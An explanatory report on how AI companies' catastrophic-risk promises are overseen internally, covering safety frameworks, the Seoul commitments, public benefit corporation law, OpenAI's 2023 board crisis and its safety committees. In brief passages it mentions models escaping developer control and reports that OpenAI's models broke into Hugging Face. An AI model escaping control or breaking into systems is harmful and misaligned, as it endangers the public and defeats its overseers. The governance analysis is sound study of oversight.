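# Internal oversight of AI companies' commitments to prevent catastrophic risks

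## What companies promise and who inside can enforce it

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised, in a growing number of published documents, to keep those models from causing extreme harm. A model might, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, automate attacks on power grids, or escape its developer's control. This danger is usually called catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass deaths or very large economic damage, though each company sets its own threshold. Internal oversight is the work of the people and bodies, inside a company or tied to it by its founding documents, who check that it keeps these promises. Some of them can stop a release, but many can only advise.

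Internal oversight matters because outsiders see little of how AI companies develop their models. A company can work on a model for months before the public can use it, and in that time it decides whether to keep training, what protections to add and when to launch. Governments have begun to regulate parts of this process, but the companies wrote most of the promises themselves and chose who would enforce them.

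### Four kinds of promise

Companies make their broadest promises in charters and mission statements. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Fiduciary duty is a legal term, but the law doesn't obviously recognise such a duty to humanity, since it would be hard to sue on humanity's behalf.

General principles are a little closer to daily business. Google's *Our AI Principles* include deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), accepts a responsibility to minimise harm, which "includes of course preventing catastrophic harm", and says the company expects to revise its principles as it learns. In these texts, neither company names a person or committee to weigh the benefits against the risks or to decide that a harm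 is too great.

Safety frameworks are much more specific. These are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards (security, monitoring, limits on access). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks.

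The fourth kind of promise, to share the benefits of AI, concerns money and access. Some of these promises are aspirations, such as the aim in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* of "distributing the benefits of this technology as widely as possible". Others include a dollar amount, so outsiders can at least count the money. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in the company, "will initially focus on a $25B commitment".

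The strength of a promise in these documents depends largely on its verb, as the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities). OpenAI's "We do not deploy" is a flat commitment. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, writes that if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, "we aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". It could keep that promise without ever sharing anything. Elon Musk's xAI writes that if continuing to run a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which commits it to nothing because it could always have done so.

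"Will" can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI says it will have third parties stress-test its safeguards, but only if it decides that a deployment warrants this and if good testing is available. Even the flat sentence about High capability requires somebody to decide what "sufficiently" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and that readers could not tell who had the final say or a veto.

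Companies also rewrite these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because the technology has changed a lot in that time. But a company that can amend its framework can loosen a promise instead of breaking it, so the power to approve amendments matters about as much as the power to approve releases. Stelling and colleagues add that without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from backsliding.

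### The Seoul commitments and what became of them

Most of these frameworks exist because of a promise made at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

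*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy database AGORA reproduces, contains eight commitments. The companies would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how they would keep risks below them. If they could not stay below them, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

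Commitment VI covers internal oversight. Companies would develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and would assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out the other commitments. Each company decides which roles to assign and how much is sufficient, and there is no penalty for falling short. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the deal in the government's announcement but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

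Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve that had published a framework. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that broke the promise, including all three Chinese ones. That is a poor record for a promise that required only a document. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, so the largest American developers have a better record than the raw count suggests.

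METR, which recorded only whether accountability arrangements were present, found that all twelve companies described some. Stelling and colleagues compared the arrangements with practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave them a median score of 20% for risk governance, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. The companies did best at describing how they reach a go/no-go decision on a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did far worse at naming anyone independent enough to object. I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages, because the graders assessed documents, so a company with an excellent audit team that it never mentions would score zero for audit.

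### Who can hold a mandate

A mandate is a body's written authority, which sets out what it must oversee, what it may see and what it may decide. The thing to look for in a mandate is usually binding power, the right to stop or change a decision rather than just advise on it.

A company's board of directors has the most power to enforce its promises. The board can normally replace the chief executive, so in principle it could enforce any promise it cared about, but it can lack the information to do so. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors often work part-time and rely on what management tells them. To address this, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has promised that a designated employee will report to the board every quarter on how the company is applying its policy.

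Boards can also delegate this work to a small committee of directors. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on AI risks, but a separate working group decides which issues reach the board.

A trust outside the company can also hold power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, so it influences decisions mainly by choosing who sits on the board.

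Below the board, the chief executive decides unless the company has arranged otherwise. Cohere's chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe enough to ship. Other companies put a named officer in charge of the framework (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer) or have a group of staff review the evidence and make recommendations (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group). The "Frontier AI Governance Board" at G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is also a staff group, despite its name. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel, and it escalates serious breaches to the company's executives.

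An internal audit unit is independent of management, checks whether controls work, and reports to the board. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because of a sentence placing its framework under the company's general audit procedures.

Risk managers prefer to have one group be responsible for decisions, another challenge them, and auditors check both. Stelling and colleagues could not determine whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The difference matters because someone who approves a launch and then reviews the approval is checking their own work.

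Neither an internal nor an external ethics board is ideal. Schuett and colleagues argue that insiders can get information more easily, but management can disband their board and make life unpleasant for them. An external board can bind the company by contract, which is why few companies will agree to one. In 2023, the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues found with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. Google's external AI council, announced in 2019, ended after one week because of a dispute over its members.

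### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the company, purpose or people they serve. How much they may do for safety depends on whom or what that duty covers.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary corporation must seek to maximise long-term value for the stockholders. They may consider everyone else only as a means to that end, according to the summary of case law in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). This still leaves room for caution, because a model that helped start a pandemic would also badly damage the share price. Directors' legal position is weaker if they give up profit purely for the public's sake.

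Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Directors may therefore openly put safety ahead of profit.

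A recent case shows how well the law protects directors of public benefit corporations (PBCs). MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash in 2025. A committee of its directors approved a deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have looked harder for a better price. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors need not get the highest price for stockholders, even when control of the company changes hands. The court also relied on a safe harbour in the statute, under which directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

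The statute requires a board to balance interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. An AI company's board could therefore cite the statute to defend delaying a lucrative launch on safety grounds but, unfortunately, also to defend launching despite safety evidence it had read and considered.

There are also few people who could complain. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. For a private company worth $300 billion, that is a $6 billion stake. Once the shares are listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough, which makes a suit far easier to bring, though no easier to win. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years,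 but only to its stockholders.

Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who argues that because neither the OpenAI Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". I think this is right about enforcement but slightly overstated as a reading of the duty, since people a catastrophe would kill are surely "materially affected".

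The safe harbour covers only informed decisions, so directors who refused to look at bad test results would risk losing it. The PBC form compels little by default, but a company can choose stricter terms. Its certificate may require public reports or outside certification. It may also provide that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty or bad faith. Without such a provision, the statute rules this out for directors who have no conflict of interest.

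### Five questions for any mandate

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for anyone designing an ethics board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides (and whether its decisions bind) and its resources. For judging a mandate that already exists, a slightly different list is more useful:

1. What triggers a review?
2. What may the body see?
3. Does its decision bind?
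4. Whom do its members serve, and who can remove them?
5. What follows a breach?

Larch, an invented company, is ten days from launching a model. In its framework, Larch promises not to release a model above its biological threshold until safeguards "sufficiently reduce" the risk. New tests put the model above the threshold. Larch's filter blocks 97 of every 100 dangerous test requests, but the company's testers found a way around it in two days. A safety group of seven employees reviews "new frontier models", and a committee of three directors may reverse any release decision. The chief executive wants to launch on time because a rival is about to launch too.

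The review might never start, because Larch's product team calls the model version 4.1, an update, and the framework covers only new models. Triggers that depend on measurement are harder to avoid. Naver, for example, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

If the group does meet and gets a two-page summary from the launch team, it will read about the 97 requests but perhaps not about the two days. With the full test logs and the right to order more tests, it would have a fair chance of catching the problem.

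It votes five to two for a six-week delay. Under its mandate this is only a recommendation, and the chief executive, who honestly believes that 97% is sufficient, can overrule it that afternoon. The directors' committee has binding power, but nobody has to notify it before the launch. If Larch runs the model on its own servers, the committee can withdraw it, but only after a week of exposure. If Larch has let the public download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the committee cannot reverse the release. A veto is much weaker without a right to advance notice, and weaker still if the chief executive can amend the framework the night before and raise the threshold.

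The five who voted for delay may also be risking their careers. They work for a research head whose bonus depends on the launch, and any of them could be moved to another project by the summer. The three directors seem safer, but they depend on whoever elects them. If the chief executive controls most of the votes, the committee keeps its power only as long as the chief executive allows it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company should not be able to remove ethics board members over the substance of their decisions, and the same protection would help here.

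Say Larch launches anyway, without telling the committee, and the facts come out a month later. If the framework doesn't specify what happens after a breach, there will probably be little consequence. The framework could instead require a written account to the full board, publication within a fixed number of days, or a cut in executives' pay. If it has no such requirements, or they fail, overseers can still resign publicly. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

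## OpenAI's Charter and the removal of its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as strong a mandate as an internal overseer can have. It controlled the whole company, its legal duty was to the company's mission, and it could fire the chief executive without anyone's permission. The board fired him that month and agreed to reinstate him four days later.

### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

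This board was supposed to protect the promises in OpenAI's Charter, a one-page document from 2018. In it, OpenAI defines its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so, which means that in principle it could succeed without building AGI first, or even if it ceased to exist.

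Several commitments in OpenAI's Charter concern catastrophic risks. OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It expects to need a lot of money, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broadly shared benefits. It also promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to push other developers to adopt that research. It expects to publish less of its research over time, for safety and security reasons.

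The Charter's most unusual commitment is the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

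Companies don't normally promise to help a rival win, as OpenAI did in its Charter. The words "we commit" are firm, but nearly everything around them is open to interpretation. OpenAI didn't name anyone to decide whether a rival was value-aligned or to estimate its chances, so managers who wanted to keep competing could judge the rival careless. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The company therefore had to stay near the front of the field while being ready to stop competing, and it needed someone willing to tell it when to stop.

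### A board with full legal control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. They state that the nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to advance "the private gain of any person". The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to that purpose ahead of any investor.

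The Charter's duty to humanity had some legal basis. In Delaware the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A lawsuit on humanity's behalf is therefore possible, but only if a state official chooses to bring it.

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

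The board could decide almost anything, but it was not always well informed. Toner testified in 2026 that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed.

### The firing and the return

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job at the company. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit within hours.

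Over the next few days, Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole workforce, signed a letter threatening to resign and go to Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever signed it too. The board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. On 21 November, the board gave in and agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

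Three of the four directors who had voted for the removal, Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. IMD, a Swiss business school, pointed out at the time that all three who left were known to worry about the harm AI could do. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. In March 2024 the board brought Altman back as a director and added three people with long experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann (the Gates Foundation), Nicole Seligman (Sony) and Fidji Simo (Instacart). It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission.

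### Competing explanations

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review Altman's firing. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the firing to a loss of trust and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". They also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

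The company used this to answer its critics. Taylor told reporters that there had been "a significant breakdown in trust" between the old board and the two executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), and the new board declared full confidence in both men. The lawyers worked for a board that had taken over as part of Altman's return, and the public got only a few paragraphs from their three-month investigation. Still, it wasn't a whitewash, because the lawyers accepted that the old board had given its real reasons for firing Altman. The summary doesn't say whether he had in fact been less than candid.

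Toner and McCauley replied in a joint statement that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and "resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

The public learned much more in the spring of 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it for abandoning its charitable goals. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour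 rather than any one incident. She also thought that OpenAI had given safety less priority once it had a for-profit arm. McCauley said that smaller interactions had given her "real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman, Courthouse News reported.

All four witnesses had sided against Altman in 2023, at least in private. But they were under oath, two of them had worked with him daily, and their accounts agree on the main point.

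The testimony is also consistent with the findings of the WilmerHale review. The directors acted because they had concluded that they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them, not because a particular product had alarmed them. They had few other sources of information, and had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. A board without reliable information can't oversee safety or anything else, so people are wrong to cite the review as proof that the affair had nothing to do with safety.

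### Why the power failed

No court or regulator intervened, and no shareholder had the votes to remove the directors. The board had full legal control of OpenAI, but it gave way because nearly all of the company's employees were about to leave.

OpenAI depended on its researchers and engineers, and the board couldn't order them to stay. Some people signed the staff letter for reasons other than devotion to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared that the company would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Her fear was reasonable, which is a bad sign for the governance structure, because it means that even employees who shared the board's concerns had good reason to side against the board.

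Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible because it already supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and could have put the same people back to work quickly. Researchers who leave a laboratory usually have to find money and computers before they can start again. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed this computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The Charter supports that view, since OpenAI can fulfil its mission by helping others achieve it. But if the board had acted on this view in 2023, it would have kept a much smaller OpenAI while its former staff built the same models at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in charge of them.

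The directors might have kept some of the staff if they had made their case in public. IAI News' *We need to democratize AI* complained that four people had made the decision and explained it only in the vaguest terms. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a clear reason for the firing, according to the news site The Slop.

The board had evidence, but its best witnesses were of little help in the week it needed them. Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati had supplied the documents behind the decision, but both still worked at the company, and publishing the material would probably have exposed them. Murati supported the removal in private while also talking to Altman about a possible return. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that she replied "Sam this is very bad" when he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction.

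### Whether the board simply did it badly

A simpler explanation is that the directors botched the removal. WilmerHale found that they rushed, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and never let Altman respond to their concerns. They also didn't expect the firing to destabilise the company, even though Altman was one of the best-known chief executives in the world. Sutskever had been collecting evidence for about a year, so they had time to commission an investigation, find a successor who would stay, and write an explanation that employees could read on the first day. If a competent board with the same powers would have succeeded, the case is weak evidence about nonprofit control.

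Better preparation might well have changed the result, but some of the board's mistakes were hard to avoid because it couldn't consult the people it depended on and also keep its plan secret. If the directors had warned Microsoft or opened a formal inquiry, Altman would probably have heard about it and could have rallied the staff before the vote instead of after it. Even a well-prepared board would have faced employees who were free to leave and an investor, Microsoft, that could hire them.

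The size of the decision also mattered. Firing a popular chief executive forces every employee to pick a side within days, whereas few would resign over a six-week delay to one model. The events of 2023 are therefore weak evidence against narrower powers, such as the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has to halt a release.

Commentators have drawn different lessons. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, reported on a paper suggesting that boards without clear accountability can destabilise their companies, particularly when the mission is broad or hard to measure. An article in Lawfare argued that companies should do more to insulate their overseers from the profit motive and the ordinary hierarchy. These views are compatible. The 2023 directors didn't have to justify their decision to anyone, which may be why they explained it so poorly, but they also couldn't enforce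 it without the support of the staff and Microsoft.

### The loss of the word "safely"

Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had since removed the word "safely" from the short description of its mission in the nonprofit's annual tax return. This wording has some legal weight, because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its purpose.

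In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns year by year. The early versions mentioned "safe AI technology" but did not use the word "safely". OpenAI added that word in 2022, when the mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Only the returns for 2022 and 2023 included "safely", although Gioino writes that every return before the one for 2024 did.

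Dropping "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return was a smaller change than the headlines suggest. The new sentence almost exactly repeats the mission in the 2018 Charter, which never included the word, so OpenAI mostly aligned the return with its older text. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar who first noticed the change, argues in an essay for The Fletcher School that this and other changes explicitly signal that profits now come before safety. One line on a tax form is not enough evidence for that conclusion. When OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it accepted a stricter rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security matters. Still, OpenAI could have kept the word without any disadvantage, and it also dropped the promise to be unconstrained by financial return.

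### Whether stop-and-assist still stands

Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, but that the company had given little public indication of how it regards the obligation.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both included the Charter in their terms for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the use of those principles as a commitment in itself, which gives an enforcer more grounds to act. Neither text clearly prevents OpenAI from rewriting the clause. The California memorandum lists six actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, including any change to the company's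 mission, but amending the Charter isn't one of them.

OpenAI has also stopped publicizing the promise. An earlier OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The five principles that Altman published in April 2026 don't include it. The closest statement in them is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman didn't withdraw the Charter, so Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding from this that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. But in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

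Not For Private Gain notes that Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, any rival at a similar level probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, which is the Charter's example of what would trigger its commitment. The commitment would then depend on whether such a rival is ahead of OpenAI, and whether it is value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI hasn't said who would decide that. The coalition has asked it to explain, in its first annual report on the mission, what it has done to prepare.

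## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee

The board that fired Sam Altman had the power to dismiss the chief executive but could hardly use it in practice. OpenAI now relies on two bodies with smaller powers. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations to the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of directors that can halt a release.

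### One release, step by step

The SAG works from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025), which covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The framework focuses on severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

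If OpenAI trained a model that might help a beginner make a known biological weapon, someone would first have to establish that the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any update that proves unexpectedly capable. It also covers major new agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. The SAG decides unclear cases, so a product team couldn't escape review just by calling its model an update, as Larch's team did.

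Staff then test the model's capabilities, starting with automated tests. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide its real ability. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.

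The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. Test scores inform the conclusion but don't determine it. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, so the conclusion depends a lot on who the SAG's members are.

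If the SAG finds that the model has High capability, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before launching it. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for users who get round the refusals, or limit access to people it trusts. To check the monitoring, it might measure how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way round the refusals, or how many accounts its testers can open without detection.

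The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

According to the online critique, the standard is nearly empty. Safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk would be enough for any model, however dangerous, so the standard doesn't specify how strong they must be. This is a fair criticism. OpenAI can also relax the standard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. It would have to announce the change, believe that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

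"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can act without the SAG, which OpenAI explicitly says can't "filibuster". The chief executive also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. Within a year, the chief executive could therefore replace a member who objects too often.

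The SAG still has some use, because there would be a record if the chief executive overruled it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can usually get a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

The Safety and Security Committee comes last. Under the April 2025 text, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leaders. But the full board holds the power to reverse a decision, and the text doesn't require anyone to notify the committee before a launch. OpenAI's later agreements with two state attorneys general are stronger on both points.

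| Step | Who acts | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the framework covers an unclear case | SAG | Yes, but leadership can act without the SAG |
| Decide whether the model has crossed a threshold | SAG | Partly: a finding of High means the model needs safeguards, but the SAG only recommends what to do next |
| Judge the safeguards | SAG | No |
| Approve or refuse the launch | Chief executive or delegate | Yes, unless the SSC or the board steps in |
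| Review the launch decision | SSC | Yes: under the 2025 agreements the SSC can halt the release |
| Amend the framework | SAG recommends, leadership decides | Yes, unless the board reverses it |

The SSC has no role in approving amendments to the Preparedness Framework. In September 2024, OpenAI said it would develop an integrated safety framework for launches and that the SSC would approve this framework, but it may have been a different document from the Preparedness Framework.

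### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI is replacing its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this on 18 August, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company said the attack was not the only reason. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, its models were also approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dates largely from 2023.

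Astra was the model closest to a threshold. Early that month OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model at Critical, the level above High, can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework contains very little about such models. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards meeting a Critical standard, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

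OpenAI didn't manage this. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI released Astra at about the same time, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The company appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains the company's controls from training to deployment but is not a new version of the framework.

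Not For Private Gain accused OpenAI of improvising Astra's safeguards instead of taking them from an existing standard. OpenAI could reply that it promised to specify safeguards but did not say where, so a blog post is enough. A blog post probably does satisfy the framework's wording. But OpenAI still wrote the standard for Critical models while it was waiting to release one, which a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

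The April 2025 text also still describes OpenAI as it was before the restructuring of October 2025, even though the company said it would review the framework at least once a year. A separate Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, exists to comply with Californian and European law. Readers need other sources to learn what the SSC can do.

### How the committee became independent

The SSC began as a much weaker body. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May of that year. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The remaining five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness, so Altman and people who worked for him held six of the nine seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's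 safety processes, so most of its members were reviewing their own work.

Two directors joined over the following months. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and studies AI safety, joined while Altman was still a member, according to OpenAI's announcement of his appointment.

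The review led to a much better design. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman and the five employees were no longer on it. D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, so at least one member had shown he was willing to oppose him.

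The committee's powers grew as well. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and together with the full board it could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. It had already reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The board had set out the committee's authority in a resolution the day before the announcement. OpenAI has never published that resolution, although its agreement with California relies on it.

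Up to this point, OpenAI had done all of this voluntarily. A board that creates a committee can normally abolish it or put the chief executive back on it.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to object because they supervise charities, but they agreed not to in exchange for a list of commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC.

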